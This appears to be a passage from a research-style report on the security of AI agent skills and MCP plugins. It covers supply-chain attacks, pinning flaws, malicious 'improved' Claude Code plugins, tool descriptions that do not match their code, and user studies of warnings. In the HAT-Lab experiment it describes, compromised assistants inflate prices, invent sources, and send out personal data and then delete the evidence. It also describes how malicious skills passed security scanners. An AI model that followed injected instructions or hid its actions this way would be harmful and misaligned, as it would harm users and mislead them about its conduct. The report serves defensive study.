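The skill instructed the assistant to follow the latest online documentation for a Google design tool, install anything it needed, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. Honest developers give similar instructions, but this documentation address belonged to AIR. AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks, and assistants that used the skill then followed the new instructions.

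In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and that every scanner the firm tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it safe. A careful reviewer might have noticed that the address did not belong to Google, but no scanner could have found instructions that AIR had not yet written.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but this is the company's own figure and not a count of victims. AIR designed the changed page to do no harm, and it collected only the user's email address.

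In August, the AI security company Zenity found real attackers using a similar delay. The attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh under almost identical names, waited until people had installed the copies, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had been installed more than 1.7 million times.

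That total can include the same person many times, as well as installations from before the skills became harmful. Zenity did not know how many people had lost data. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users still had to delete copies from their own computers.

Attackers can also take over a skill that someone else wrote. Some marketplaces list skills without storing them, and the user's computer downloads the files from GitHub. If the developer renames or abandons their account, an attacker may be able to claim the old name and publish different files at the same address.

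Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills, in seven repositories, that were vulnerable to this attack. The most popular had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. The researchers reserved the account names so that attackers could not use them, and advised the marketplaces to store their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is meant to stop unapproved changes. Git, the tool developers use to track changes, calculates an identifier from each version's contents, and the marketplace records the identifier of the version it reviewed. The user's coding assistant should then install only that version. Pinning would have stopped the later changes Zenity found, as long as the marketplace had pinned the harmless version, but not AIR's test, because the page that changed was outside the skill.

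AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw that undermined pinning in four coding assistants. Each assistant requested the pinned version but never checked that the code it received was that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, which would run with the user's permissions. An automatic update could bring in that code without the user clicking anything.

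| Coding assistant | First fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic released it on 16 June 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No fix found in the changelog by 27 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public records. It found the change in Codex's release notes but no mention of the fix in Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179. Someone who updates only for security fixes would have had no obvious reason to install that version.

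AIR wrote that the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable", which is an estimate of exposure and doesn't measure how many attackers used it. An attacker first had to control a plugin's repository, for example by stealing the developer's account. Still, the flaw was a serious problem for the marketplace argument, because the user could receive different code even if the store had reviewed the right code and pinned it correctly.

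The flaw was an ordinary bug, and the fix was to compare the downloaded version with the one the marketplace had approved. The flaw does not show that pinning is a bad idea, but the marketplace cannot enforce a pin by itself, because the final check happens on the user's computer, in software that another company may have written.

### Fake Claude Code plugins

In late November 2026, AIR reported a campaign that had been running since July, in which an attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code. These versions kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect anything, but on Windows they also installed a program that steals passwords.

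Part of the attack used a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with a valid digital signature. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder. The signature correctly identified the updater's developer but did not cover the malicious file.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

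- 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills.
- 51 were connected to a fake computer version of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.
- 20 belonged to legitimate developers whose repositories the attacker had compromised.
- Three offered fake AI desktop applications.

The number of repositories is a poor guide to the number of infected computers. Some copies may never have been installed, while one popular copy could have infected many machines. Five of the malicious repositories together had 2,482 stars, but AIR suspected that the attacker had inflated the total to make the repositories look trustworthy.

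One of the skills was still listed on skills.sh with three passed security checks. Nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so a search of its records would not have found them. The attacker's original account was gone by then, but the copies under other people's accounts remained available.

Microsoft can uninstall a bad extension remotely, which would help with this kind of attack, but malicious extensions also get into its store. Koi's *When Both Marketplaces Fall* describes some with 2.7 million recorded downloads from the Visual Studio Code store. Many of the downloads were fake, but Koi estimates that the real ones still exposed thousands of developers.

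### Who gets malware scanning from Anthropic

Anthropic scans third-party skills and plugins for malicious content only for Enterprise customers, not for people on free, individual or Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scan is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

The scan runs when someone uploads or edits a skill or plugin, and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail". A failed item stays blocked unless an authorised person in the organisation allows it. This is sensible because the employee who wants the plugin usually cannot overrule the result alone.

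Even for Enterprise customers, the scan does not cover MCP servers, skills that were in the organisation before scanning was turned on, or organisations with certain privacy settings, including those for American health data. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says that skills uploaded through the API are not scanned either, and tells those customers to review skills themselves and pin the version.

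Organisations can also require a person to approve a skill before colleagues can install it. According to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, each update then goes through the same review, and everyone stays on the approved version until the update passes. This closes much of the gap that Zenity's attackers used, but it depends on a reviewer who can judge the update.

Novaknown criticises Anthropic for selling plugin access to small companies while reserving the malware scan for large ones. The Team plan is for 2 to 150 people, and the Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, so a company with ten employees would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs to get the scan. The criticism is fair, because a small company is less likely to have its own security staff and Anthropic has already built the scanner. Extending the scan to small companies would add to Anthropic's costs, but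 it would protect the customers least able to check plugins themselves.

### Known malware and honest plugins

The case for marketplace checking is strongest for known malware. Once researchers have identified a malicious file or publisher, a store can block it for everyone, and no user has to understand how it works. A store can also keep its own copies of plugins, review every update and refuse file types that its scanners cannot read. These measures would make old attacks much harder to reuse, though they would not stop every new one.

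Marketplace review can miss plugins that are not malicious but are dangerous together. Neither plugin in LayerX's calendar attack contained malware, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved both. Anthropic's scan would not have examined either, because both connect to Claude through MCP. Even if the scan covered them, it would be looking for malicious plugins, and Anthropic says it won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious.

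A store could not realistically review every combination of plugins. Xiong and Zhang counted 68,096 skills on ClawHub in July, enough to form about 2.3 billion pairs. The store could label plugins that read text from outsiders and those that can take actions, but only the assistant could act on the labels.

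## Whether plugin descriptions match what plugins do

Users can consent to a plugin's access only if they know what the plugin does, and most of them learn this from its description. The plugin's developer writes that description, and the model relies on it too, without seeing the code. If a tool is described as only looking up the weather but also records every city looked up, the description will not reveal this to the user or the model.

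The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not check a tool's description against its code. Under its specification, hosts should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and users should understand each tool before they authorise it. The protocol cannot enforce either rule. The two are also hard to follow together, because an untrusted description is often the user's only source of information about a tool.

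Developers can add four yes-or-no labels to a tool, stating whether it only reads data, whether it can make destructive changes, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed in March that the labels are only hints. At that time, no host showed them in its approval prompts.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools in a random sample had no labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools but records only their labels. Researchers would have to examine the tools' code to find out how many labels are true.

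### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tool descriptions with the tools' code in 2,214 servers. They used the servers written in Python, the most common language, from a collection that earlier researchers had gathered from several marketplaces. These servers contained 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had descriptions to compare.

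The researchers counted a mismatch if a tool's function differed from its description, or if running the tool had an effect that the description left out. They write this as Φclaim ≠ Φact or Ψact ⊈ Ψclaim, where Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is its set of effects. An effect that the description mentions but the code never produces does not count as a mismatch under the second condition.

For each tool, a program collected the main function, the project's other functions it relied on (up to three calls away), and sensitive operations such as network requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the description with this code twice, once to judge whether they were consistent and once to judge whether they were inconsistent. If its answers conflicted, the researchers used a third prompt to have it weigh both explanations and decide. They did not run the tools.

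To validate the method, two researchers independently reviewed each of 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. A third settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In this sample, the prompt about consistency found 47% of the mismatches when used alone. The prompt about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it flagged were false. The full method found 97%, and 4% of those it flagged were false.

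The 97% somewhat overstates how well the method finds mismatches, because the method had flagged half the tools in the test sample but only about one in nine in the full collection. If 5 in every 200 tools the method passed have a mismatch, it missed about 380 mismatched tools and found roughly 83% of the total. The study's overall figures are therefore probably a little low.

Shi and colleagues found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all tools and 11.20% of those with descriptions. They found at least one mismatch in 775 servers (35.00%), but 183 servers (8.27%), each with three or more, accounted for 60.30% of the total. Mismatched tools on the same server often had the same kind of fault, perhaps because the developer had reused a template.

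### What the mismatches look like

About three-quarters of the cases concerned the tool's function, including the most common fault, a description that promised something the code did not do (35.4% of all cases). The remaining 24.8% were undeclared side effects, found in about 470 tools, or 2.5% of the collection. The researchers counted each tool under its main fault, so some tools counted under other faults also had undeclared side effects.

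The study gives these examples from real servers:

| Fault | What the description claims | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Different function | Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Overclaimed function | Asks the user to approve an order before sending it to an exchange | Sends the order without asking |
| Undeclared function | Repeats a message | Also returns a secret key |
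| Vague description | "Process some data" | Puts a number and a name into a fixed sentence |
| Undeclared change | Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Undeclared use of resources | Returns the text of a document | Also saves intermediate files, which can fill up the disk |
| Undeclared data flow | Converts a local PDF to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

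Some of these faults are much more serious than others. Someone who asks for the weather and gets an exchange rate will notice at once. The PDF tool is more worrying, because a user might choose it to keep a confidential document on their own computer. It would return the text they wanted and give them no reason to suspect an upload.

A mismatch does not prove that the developer meant to deceive. Developers change code and forget to update the description. The Python toolkit for MCP can also take a description from a comment in the code, so a note written for other programmers may become the text the model relies on. The developer of the order tool may have expected the host to show an approval prompt, but if it doesn't, the order still goes through.

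### The chance of a mismatch among five servers

Since 35% of the servers had a mismatch, 65% had none. If someone drew five servers independently from such a collection, the chance that at least one had a mismatch would be:

1 − 0.65⁵ = 1 − 0.116 ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

Real users do not choose servers at random. They may prefer popular servers or those from large companies, whose descriptions could be more accurate. If only 10% of the servers they chose from had a mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch among five would fall to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Mismatches are also unlikely to be independent when several servers come from the same developer. If the five descriptions were either all accurate or all inaccurate, the chance would be 35%, the same as for a single server.

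Even for randomly chosen servers, 88% is not the chance of being harmed, because the user may never need the faulty tool and most of the mismatches are not undeclared side effects. The study does not report how many servers had undeclared side effects, so the same calculation can't be done for those alone.

### Incomplete and confusing descriptions

A description can be poor without being false. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied 10,831 MCP servers collected in March 2025, when the protocol was a few months old. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare descriptions with code and sort the problems into 18 categories.

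The most common problem was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases. This can confuse a model choosing between two tools called "read_file", but it does not mislead the user about what either one does. Other categories matter more for consent: 3,449 cases where the description gave an argument the wrong meaning, 931 of undeclared behaviour, 773 of side effects missing from the description and 572 of described behaviour that did not exist.

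These counts are good evidence that poor descriptions were widespread, but they are hard to turn into percentages because the paper variously calls the items it counted servers, tools and cases. It also gives no error rate for GPT-4o-mini's labels. Some of the problems may have become rarer since. In the random sample from September 2026, all but 7 of the 2,766 tools had a description, although that sample covered only servers the researchers could get running.

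Wang and colleagues also tested how much a description affects a model's choice of tool. They assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, and rewrote one server's descriptions in each group to be clear, complete and accurate. GPT-4o-mini then chose a server for each of 1,000 requests. It picked the rewritten one 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had measured how often the model chose those servers before the rewrite. Still, the effect is large enough to give developers a strong reason to polish their descriptions. Some may also be tempted to exaggerate, because the model has no access to the code and an equally clear but false description might have worked as well.

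### When written faults affect what an assistant does

Skills have similar problems, even though their descriptions are much longer. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, examined 4,556 skills that included code. Two reviewers independently compared each skill's entire instruction file with its code. They found that 428 skills (9.4%) did something relevant to security that the file did not cover.

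In another 24.3%, the file was less detailed than the code but not misleading. For example, it might say that the skill would write a report but not say in which folder. The researchers did not treat such omissions as mismatches.

The researchers' automatic checker detected 413 of the 428 mismatched skills, and about half of these used a password or key and sent it to an outside service without disclosing this. Some of these cases are probably harmless, because a program often has to send a key to the service that issued it. But a user who does not know the skill sends a key has no reason to check where it goes.

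In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues asked whether faults in how skills are written change what an assistant does. They found 1,182 contradictions in 575 skills. One skill for drawing charts listed version 6 of a software library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another. It was also described as sorting the data before drawing, but an example script left out that step.

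The researchers then built 49 tasks, each designed so that the most direct solution would run into one known fault. Three models attempted every task with no skill, with the original skill and with a repaired version, three times each. Automatic checks scored the finished work from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score with no skill | Score with the original skill | Score with the repaired skill | Runs where the fault led to failure |
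|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% |

Even the faulty skills were better than none. The models read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the differences came mainly from what they did afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash encountered the fault and still passed the relevant checks in 56% of the runs where it had read the skill. Descriptions of features that the code did not provide caused the most failures, accounting for 41 of the 97 runs in which a model failed by following a fault.

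These failure rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the faults. The study also provides little evidence about hidden harm. The researchers excluded most cases where a skill did more than its documentation described, reasoning that these are usually benign, and scored only whether the task succeeded. A skill that converted a PDF correctly while secretly uploading it could have received full marks.

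### Why the studies give different figures

Fan and colleagues found at least one fault in about two-thirds of skills, far more than the 9.4% that He and colleagues report. The two results are compatible because Fan's team counted conflicting version numbers as a fault, while He's team counted only undisclosed behaviour that affected security.

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
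|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 tools on 2,214 MCP servers | Wrong functions and undeclared effects | 9.93% of tools, 35.00% of servers |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,831 MCP servers | Inaccurate, unclear, incomplete or cluttered descriptions | Thousands of cases, but no reliable overall percentage |
| He and colleagues | 4,556 skills with code | Undisclosed behaviour relevant to security | 9.4% of skills |
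| Fan and colleagues | 575 skills | Contradictions among documents, code and the software they need | 67.4% of skills from GitHub, 64.4% from a benchmark |

The 9.93% and 9.4% figures are similar largely by coincidence. Shi's figure is for individual tools and consists mostly of mismatched functions, while the figure from He is for whole skills, which may contain several programs.

Together, the studies suggest that most faults in plugin descriptions threaten the quality of the work more than the user's security, and a capable model can often work around them. Undisclosed access and data transfers are less common, but a model's ability to finish the task doesn't protect the user from them.

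### What a careful reader could find

A careful reader could notice descriptions that are missing or too vague to be useful, powers that the developer has disclosed, such as running commands, and contradictions between documents. Fan and colleagues found 1,022 faults in skills from GitHub. Of these, 312 were conflicts within the documentation, which a patient user could in principle spot without opening the code. Finding the other 710 required comparing the documentation with the code or with outside software and services.

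Someone who read only the descriptions would not learn about the PDF upload, the leaked key or the missing approval step. A programmer could find them in the code of a local plugin, but users usually can't inspect the code of a remote connector.

A marketplace scan may not help much either. When Shi and colleagues ran four existing security scanners on 197 confirmed mismatches, the best, Snyk's Agent Scan, flagged only 50. The scanners were designed to find other problems, so this is not a fair measure of their general quality, but a clean result is still weak evidence that a description is accurate. A sandbox without network access would block the PDF upload even if nobody had noticed the mismatch.

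Even accurate descriptions would not have revealed the danger in the calendar attack, which came from the combination of plugins.

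## Whether users notice and understand the warnings

A warning protects users only if it changes what they do. Suppose someone is about to install an extension that can run commands, and the screen shows a warning that text from strangers could make the assistant misuse the extension. The user has to see the warning before clicking install and understand it well enough to realise that a calendar invitation could start a program on their computer. They also have to believe that the danger applies to them and act on it, perhaps by cancelling the installation or limiting what the extension can access.

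These four steps simplify a model by the warnings researcher Michael Wogalter, who treats motivation as a separate step. Even moderate losses at each step add up. If 60% of the users who reached each step passed it, only about 13% (0.6⁴) would pass all four. Real users do not always follow the steps in order, and some act on warnings they have misunderstood.

### Older evidence from phones and browsers

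*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the lists of permissions that Android then showed just before a user installed an app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

About 17% of both the survey respondents and the people the researchers watched looked at the permissions. Of the people watched, 42% did not know the list existed. Only 8 of the 302 survey respondents (3%) answered all three questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones, but about half of all answers included at least one right option.

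In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked 25 participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Android had 134 permissions, and people who did not know there was a separate one for sending texts often assumed that "phone calls" or "network communication" covered it. Plugin users have a similar problem, because a list of a plugin's tools does not show what else the program could do.

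In the survey, 57% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. In the interviews, only 5 of 25 people could give any details when asked. Two of those five had scored very poorly on comprehension, so they had acted on warnings they did not really understand.

A year later, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported much better results for browser warnings. The study covered more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked past to reach the website.

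| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people did not continue to a site when a full-page browser warning about malware or phishing blocked the way. These warnings were almost always correct because they appeared only for sites on a list of known dangers, and people usually lost little by heeding them. Android showed its permissions list for about 90% of apps, most of which were presumably harmless, and heeding it meant giving up the app. Three of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed said they used to read the permissions but had stopped.

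The identity warnings were often false alarms, caused by badly configured websites, and users ignored them more often. But the large gap between Firefox and Chrome suggests that warning design matters too. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to make the safe choice stand out, and the share of people who took it rose by nearly 30 percentage points, even though the new text still explained the danger poorly.

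The two studies also measured different things. Felt and colleagues recorded whether people looked at a warning and could explain it. The browser data show only whether people turned back, which someone can do at a bright red page without knowing what phishing is.

Most plugin installation screens are more like Android's permission list than browser warnings. They appear for both safe and harmful plugins, and describe what a plugin can access without indicating whether it is dangerous. If a marketplace had identified a plugin as malware, it could show a full-page warning as browsers do, which people rarely see and have good reason to believe.

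Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users clicked past Firefox's phishing warning 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warning more often than Linux users did.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on people working with an AI assistant that an attacker had compromised. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, with a working email client, CVs and a code repository, and recruited 303 people through the research platform Prolific. The participants were probably more experienced than the general public. Half used language models every day, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and 89% had a degree.

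Each participant did three of nine tasks. The instructions described the work, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, but did not mention security. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked 98.9% of the time in tests beforehand, so nearly every participant should have received a manipulated result.

| The user's task | What the attacker used | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | The letter contained an odd spelling, "Universität" |
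| Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV | The assistant exaggerated the candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | The report gave a dangerously high score |
| Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code | The assessment was wrong |
| Answer a question from the web | A web page | The assistant stopped searching and invented its sources |
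| Find a software library | A false guide in the assistant's knowledge base | The assistant recommended a malicious package |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Poor separation between the two tasks | Health details ended up in the flight booking |
| Answer email | Instructions in a message | The assistant sent out personal data and deleted the evidence |
| Compare taxi fares | A tool description | The assistant added $10 to a competitor's price |

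Only the taxi task involved a tampered plugin. The email task is also relevant because a stranger used a message to take control of an assistant that could read and send mail, much as in the calendar attack on Claude Desktop. Most of the other tasks tested whether people could spot bad work.

Li and colleagues divided the participants into three groups and showed each a different warning. One group saw a single notice at the start. Another saw a small warning beside every reply from the assistant. The third saw a dialog when the assistant produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge the dialog before continuing.

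| Warning | Group size in the methods | Group size in the results | Attacks in which participants noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people shown the warning at the start noticed it.

Li and colleagues describe the percentages in the last column as shares of participants, but the numbers make sense only as shares of tasks. For example, they report 6.8% for the 69 technical professionals who got the notice. No whole number of people out of 69 comes to 6.8%, but 14 of the group's 207 tasks does. The other groups' percentages also match shares of tasks, for a total of 128 of 909 tasks. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something.

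Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to three groups of about equal size, but their results only fit groups of 183, 60 and 60, and they don't explain the difference. If they added some participants later or moved them between groups, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

The gap between the notice and the alert is too large to be chance alone, but the gap between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives less support to the claim that interruption works best than to the claim that a visible, repeated warning works better than a single notice.

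Every group saw a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the notice at the start helped. Every task also included an attack, and people counted as noticing it if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything seemed unusual. Some might have given the same answer about normal work, and those who had just dismissed an alert had an especially obvious reason to say yes. By a stricter measure, people correctly explained what had gone wrong in 2.7% of tasks with the notice and 17.2% of tasks with the alert.

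### When an alert helped

The benefit of the alert depended heavily on the task. For cover letters, 6.3% of people noticed something with the notice and 40% did with the alert. For web searches, the shares were 9.8% and 50%. The difference was much smaller for taxi fares (7.9% and 15%) and email (9.3% and 15%).

These figures come from small groups. The 60 participants were divided among three sets of tasks, so only about 20 would have seen the alert in each task, and 15% is about three people. Still, Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that an alert helps most when people can easily check what it refers to. Users can see a strange spelling in a letter, but they would have to look up a taxi fare elsewhere to discover that the assistant had inflated it. The false instruction was in a tool description written for the model.

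A plugin warning is weak if it tells users to be careful but gives them nothing to check. For example, a user who knows that a PDF converter might upload documents still cannot see whether it has done so.

The alert also depended on something recognising suspicious output. If a real assistant could do this reliably, it could block the action without asking the user to work out what was wrong. Alerts make more sense when the assistant is unsure, but then many of them will be false alarms, and false alarms taught people to ignore browser warnings.

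### Experts, caution and trust

Technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants with every kind of warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. When the task was to find a software library, the professionals noticed none, while the others noticed 8.1%.

Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of the assistant's work but trust how it was produced. The evidence for the paradox is thin, because the difference between the groups could well be chance. Across all three warnings, professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and other participants in 84 of 552 (15.2%). A safer conclusion is that technical knowledge gave no visible protection.

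How careful people said they were also didn't predict whether they noticed attacks. Before the experiment, about three-quarters said they often or always checked an AI's work. They noticed 8.26% of attacks, compared with 8.22% for people who said they checked less often. When vendors tell users to review an assistant's actions carefully, most users may think they already do.

The experiment provides less evidence on whether people believe warnings. Li and colleagues argue that users know which tasks are risky but fail to act on it, because participants rated the medical attack as the most severe and still noticed only 7.3% of such attacks. But in the sample questionnaire, the severity question comes after an explanation of the attack, so a high rating doesn't show that the person recognised the danger while working. If participants filled in the questionnaire after each task, the explanation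 could also have made them more suspicious during the next one.

Warnings may increase trust in AI, even among users who miss attacks. Participants who missed the attacks often said they trusted AI more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional who had missed the attacks said the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that someone was looking after security.

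That reaction can be sensible when a system does catch attacks. It is dangerous when the warning only moves responsibility to the user, who may relax because it is there. But Li and colleagues had no control group without warnings, so they could not separate this effect from the ordinary experience of using an assistant that seemed to work well.

The laboratory setting could have affected the results in either direction. Participants had no real files or money at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than at home. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier browser study in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click past a warning. But real users may be in more of a hurry and may have seen the same warning many times, which could make them less careful.

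### Choosing servers from a directory

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, studied the earlier decision of which plugin to install. They first submitted a test server to three public directories of MCP servers, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama. The server offered a weather tool whose code called a second function with an almost identical name, where an attacker could have put harmful code. The researchers left that function harmless and explained in the server's documentation that it simulated an attack.

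All three directories listed the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The server contained no actual malware for a code scanner to find, so the test was a little unfair to any automatic checks. But anyone who read the documentation would have known what the server was for. A user who trusted Glama's label would have been worse informed than if there had been no label.

Song and colleagues then built an imitation directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and tested it on 20 people. Most were developers, researchers or students in software or AI, and 18 already knew something about MCP. The researchers first asked participants to choose servers for a travel-planning assistant, without mentioning any danger. Participants chose about three servers each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server.

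This is close to what chance would produce. If someone picks three of the 13 servers at random, the probability of getting at least one of the four malicious ones is:

1 − (9/13 × 8/12 × 7/11) ≈ 0.71, or 71%.

The 75% figure therefore mainly reflects how many malicious servers the researchers put in the directory. Far fewer people would pick a malicious plugin in a real directory, where they are usually a much smaller share. But the participants' judgement does not seem to have protected them. One said they paid more attention to what the servers could do.

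The researchers next told participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to identify those four. One person found all four, eight found none, and the average was 1.15. Someone who picked four servers at random would find about 1.2 on average, but Song and colleagues do not report how many servers each participant named or how many of those were harmless.

This was a much stronger warning than any real user gets, because it was specific, certain and impossible to miss. Participants saw it, and most tried to act on it, with 14 of the 20 examining source code. They had trouble recognizing the threat, since knowing that it existed did not tell them what it looked like. They tended to look for traditional signs such as file operations and outside connections, and paid less attention to instructions hidden in tool descriptions.

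Security experience did help here. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 of the four servers on average, compared with 0.7 for everyone else. One of the six found none, and the group is too small to support a firm conclusion. But the contrast with HAT-Lab is plausible, because these specialists were looking for attacks, while HAT-Lab's technical professionals were trying to finish other work. Ordinary users who install a plugin are usually trying to finish other work too, and they lack the specialist knowledge.

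### When people stop reading

In interviews after the test, nine of Song's 20 participants (45%) said they stopped closely examining warnings, permission requests and details of operations after their first few uses of MCP. Five routinely turned on automatic approval. Participants reported this themselves, and some may have been too embarrassed to admit it, so the true share could be higher.

The participant who had found all four malicious servers had also stopped checking. This developer, who also worked in security, said that after the first couple of times they would "just approve everything by default". They understood the danger best in the group, but that did not change what they did day to day. Experiments on how people approve individual actions show this habit more fully than 20 interviews can.

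Participants also relied on signs that are easy to fake or misread. At least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and security assurances could increase their trust in a platform and make them less watchful. Eighty percent thought, reasonably, that the platforms should act as gatekeepers, but the directories that accepted the test server were not doing so.

Song and colleagues also attacked five language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, through malicious servers and succeeded about 66% of the time. That figure is out of date because newer models resist such attacks much better. The findings about people are probably less outdated, although more users may have heard of prompt injection since 2025.

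### How OpenClaw users describe risk

Some users understand the danger well enough to limit access before anything goes wrong. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected Reddit posts about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026. They used GPT-5 mini to label 73,093 posts in which people described their own experience, then read a sample of 240 excerpts more closely.

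When people wrote about risk, they mostly meant the access they had given the assistant, and few described actual damage. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another had put OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from their files. A third planned to use a model running on their own computer for internal material.

One of the most detailed posts explained that OpenClaw's default settings left its control panel open to anyone who found the computer's address. As remedies, the author listed accepting connections only from the same computer, turning on the sandbox, blocking certain tools and isolating the program from the rest of the system. The author had passed all four steps and reached a solution that would keep working without their attention.

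Other users, by contrast, wanted to give their assistants more access. One was getting their assistant a phone number and a debit card. Another, who had no coding knowledge, wanted it to open programs and search the web by itself, as they had seen other people's assistants do. They may have understood and accepted the risk, but their posts don't show whether they did.

Of the 44,767 posts in which users described a result of using OpenClaw, only 1,026 (2.3%) were mainly about exposure to harm. Nearly seven times as many (6,955) were mainly about the money and computing resources it used. Each post received only one label for its result, so the first figure excludes posts that mentioned a security worry but were mainly complaints about a bill.

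Ma and colleagues found that people who limited access usually did so at setup, and many then described doing useful work within those limits. This gives some support to asking users to make one well-explained choice at installation. It is weaker evidence that limits have no drawbacks, because people who found them too restrictive may have removed them or stopped using OpenClaw without writing about it.

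### People who do not post

Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common this understanding is. Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so one enthusiast could appear many times. The people posting were early adopters of a program that was often difficult to install. Anyone who wrote about sandboxes already knew what they were, and the posts would miss people who had never heard of the danger because they had no reason to mention it.

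The silent group could include people who follow the instructions, see the assistant working and never open the settings again. It could also include careful users who set limits on the first day and had nothing to complain about. The posts cannot show which is more common.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an investigation by the security journalist Brian Krebs, who reported in March that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet and leaking keys. Their owners may have missed the warnings, misunderstood them or made a mistake.

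Zheng and colleagues think non-technical users may not know about a risk, may not know what to do about it, or may be unable to carry out the advice. The researchers did not measure how many people each barrier stops, but the Reddit post about OpenClaw's defaults illustrates the third. All four remedies in the post are sound, but a person who has never used a command line would struggle to apply any of them.

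A plain-language guide and a skill called Aegis4All, which checks OpenClaw's settings and helps fix them, could help people who understand the danger but can't configure the program. But worried users would have to install another plugin whose code they can't judge, and the people who most need it are the least likely to look for it. Safer default settings would reach them without their having to do anything.

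### The missing test of installation warnings

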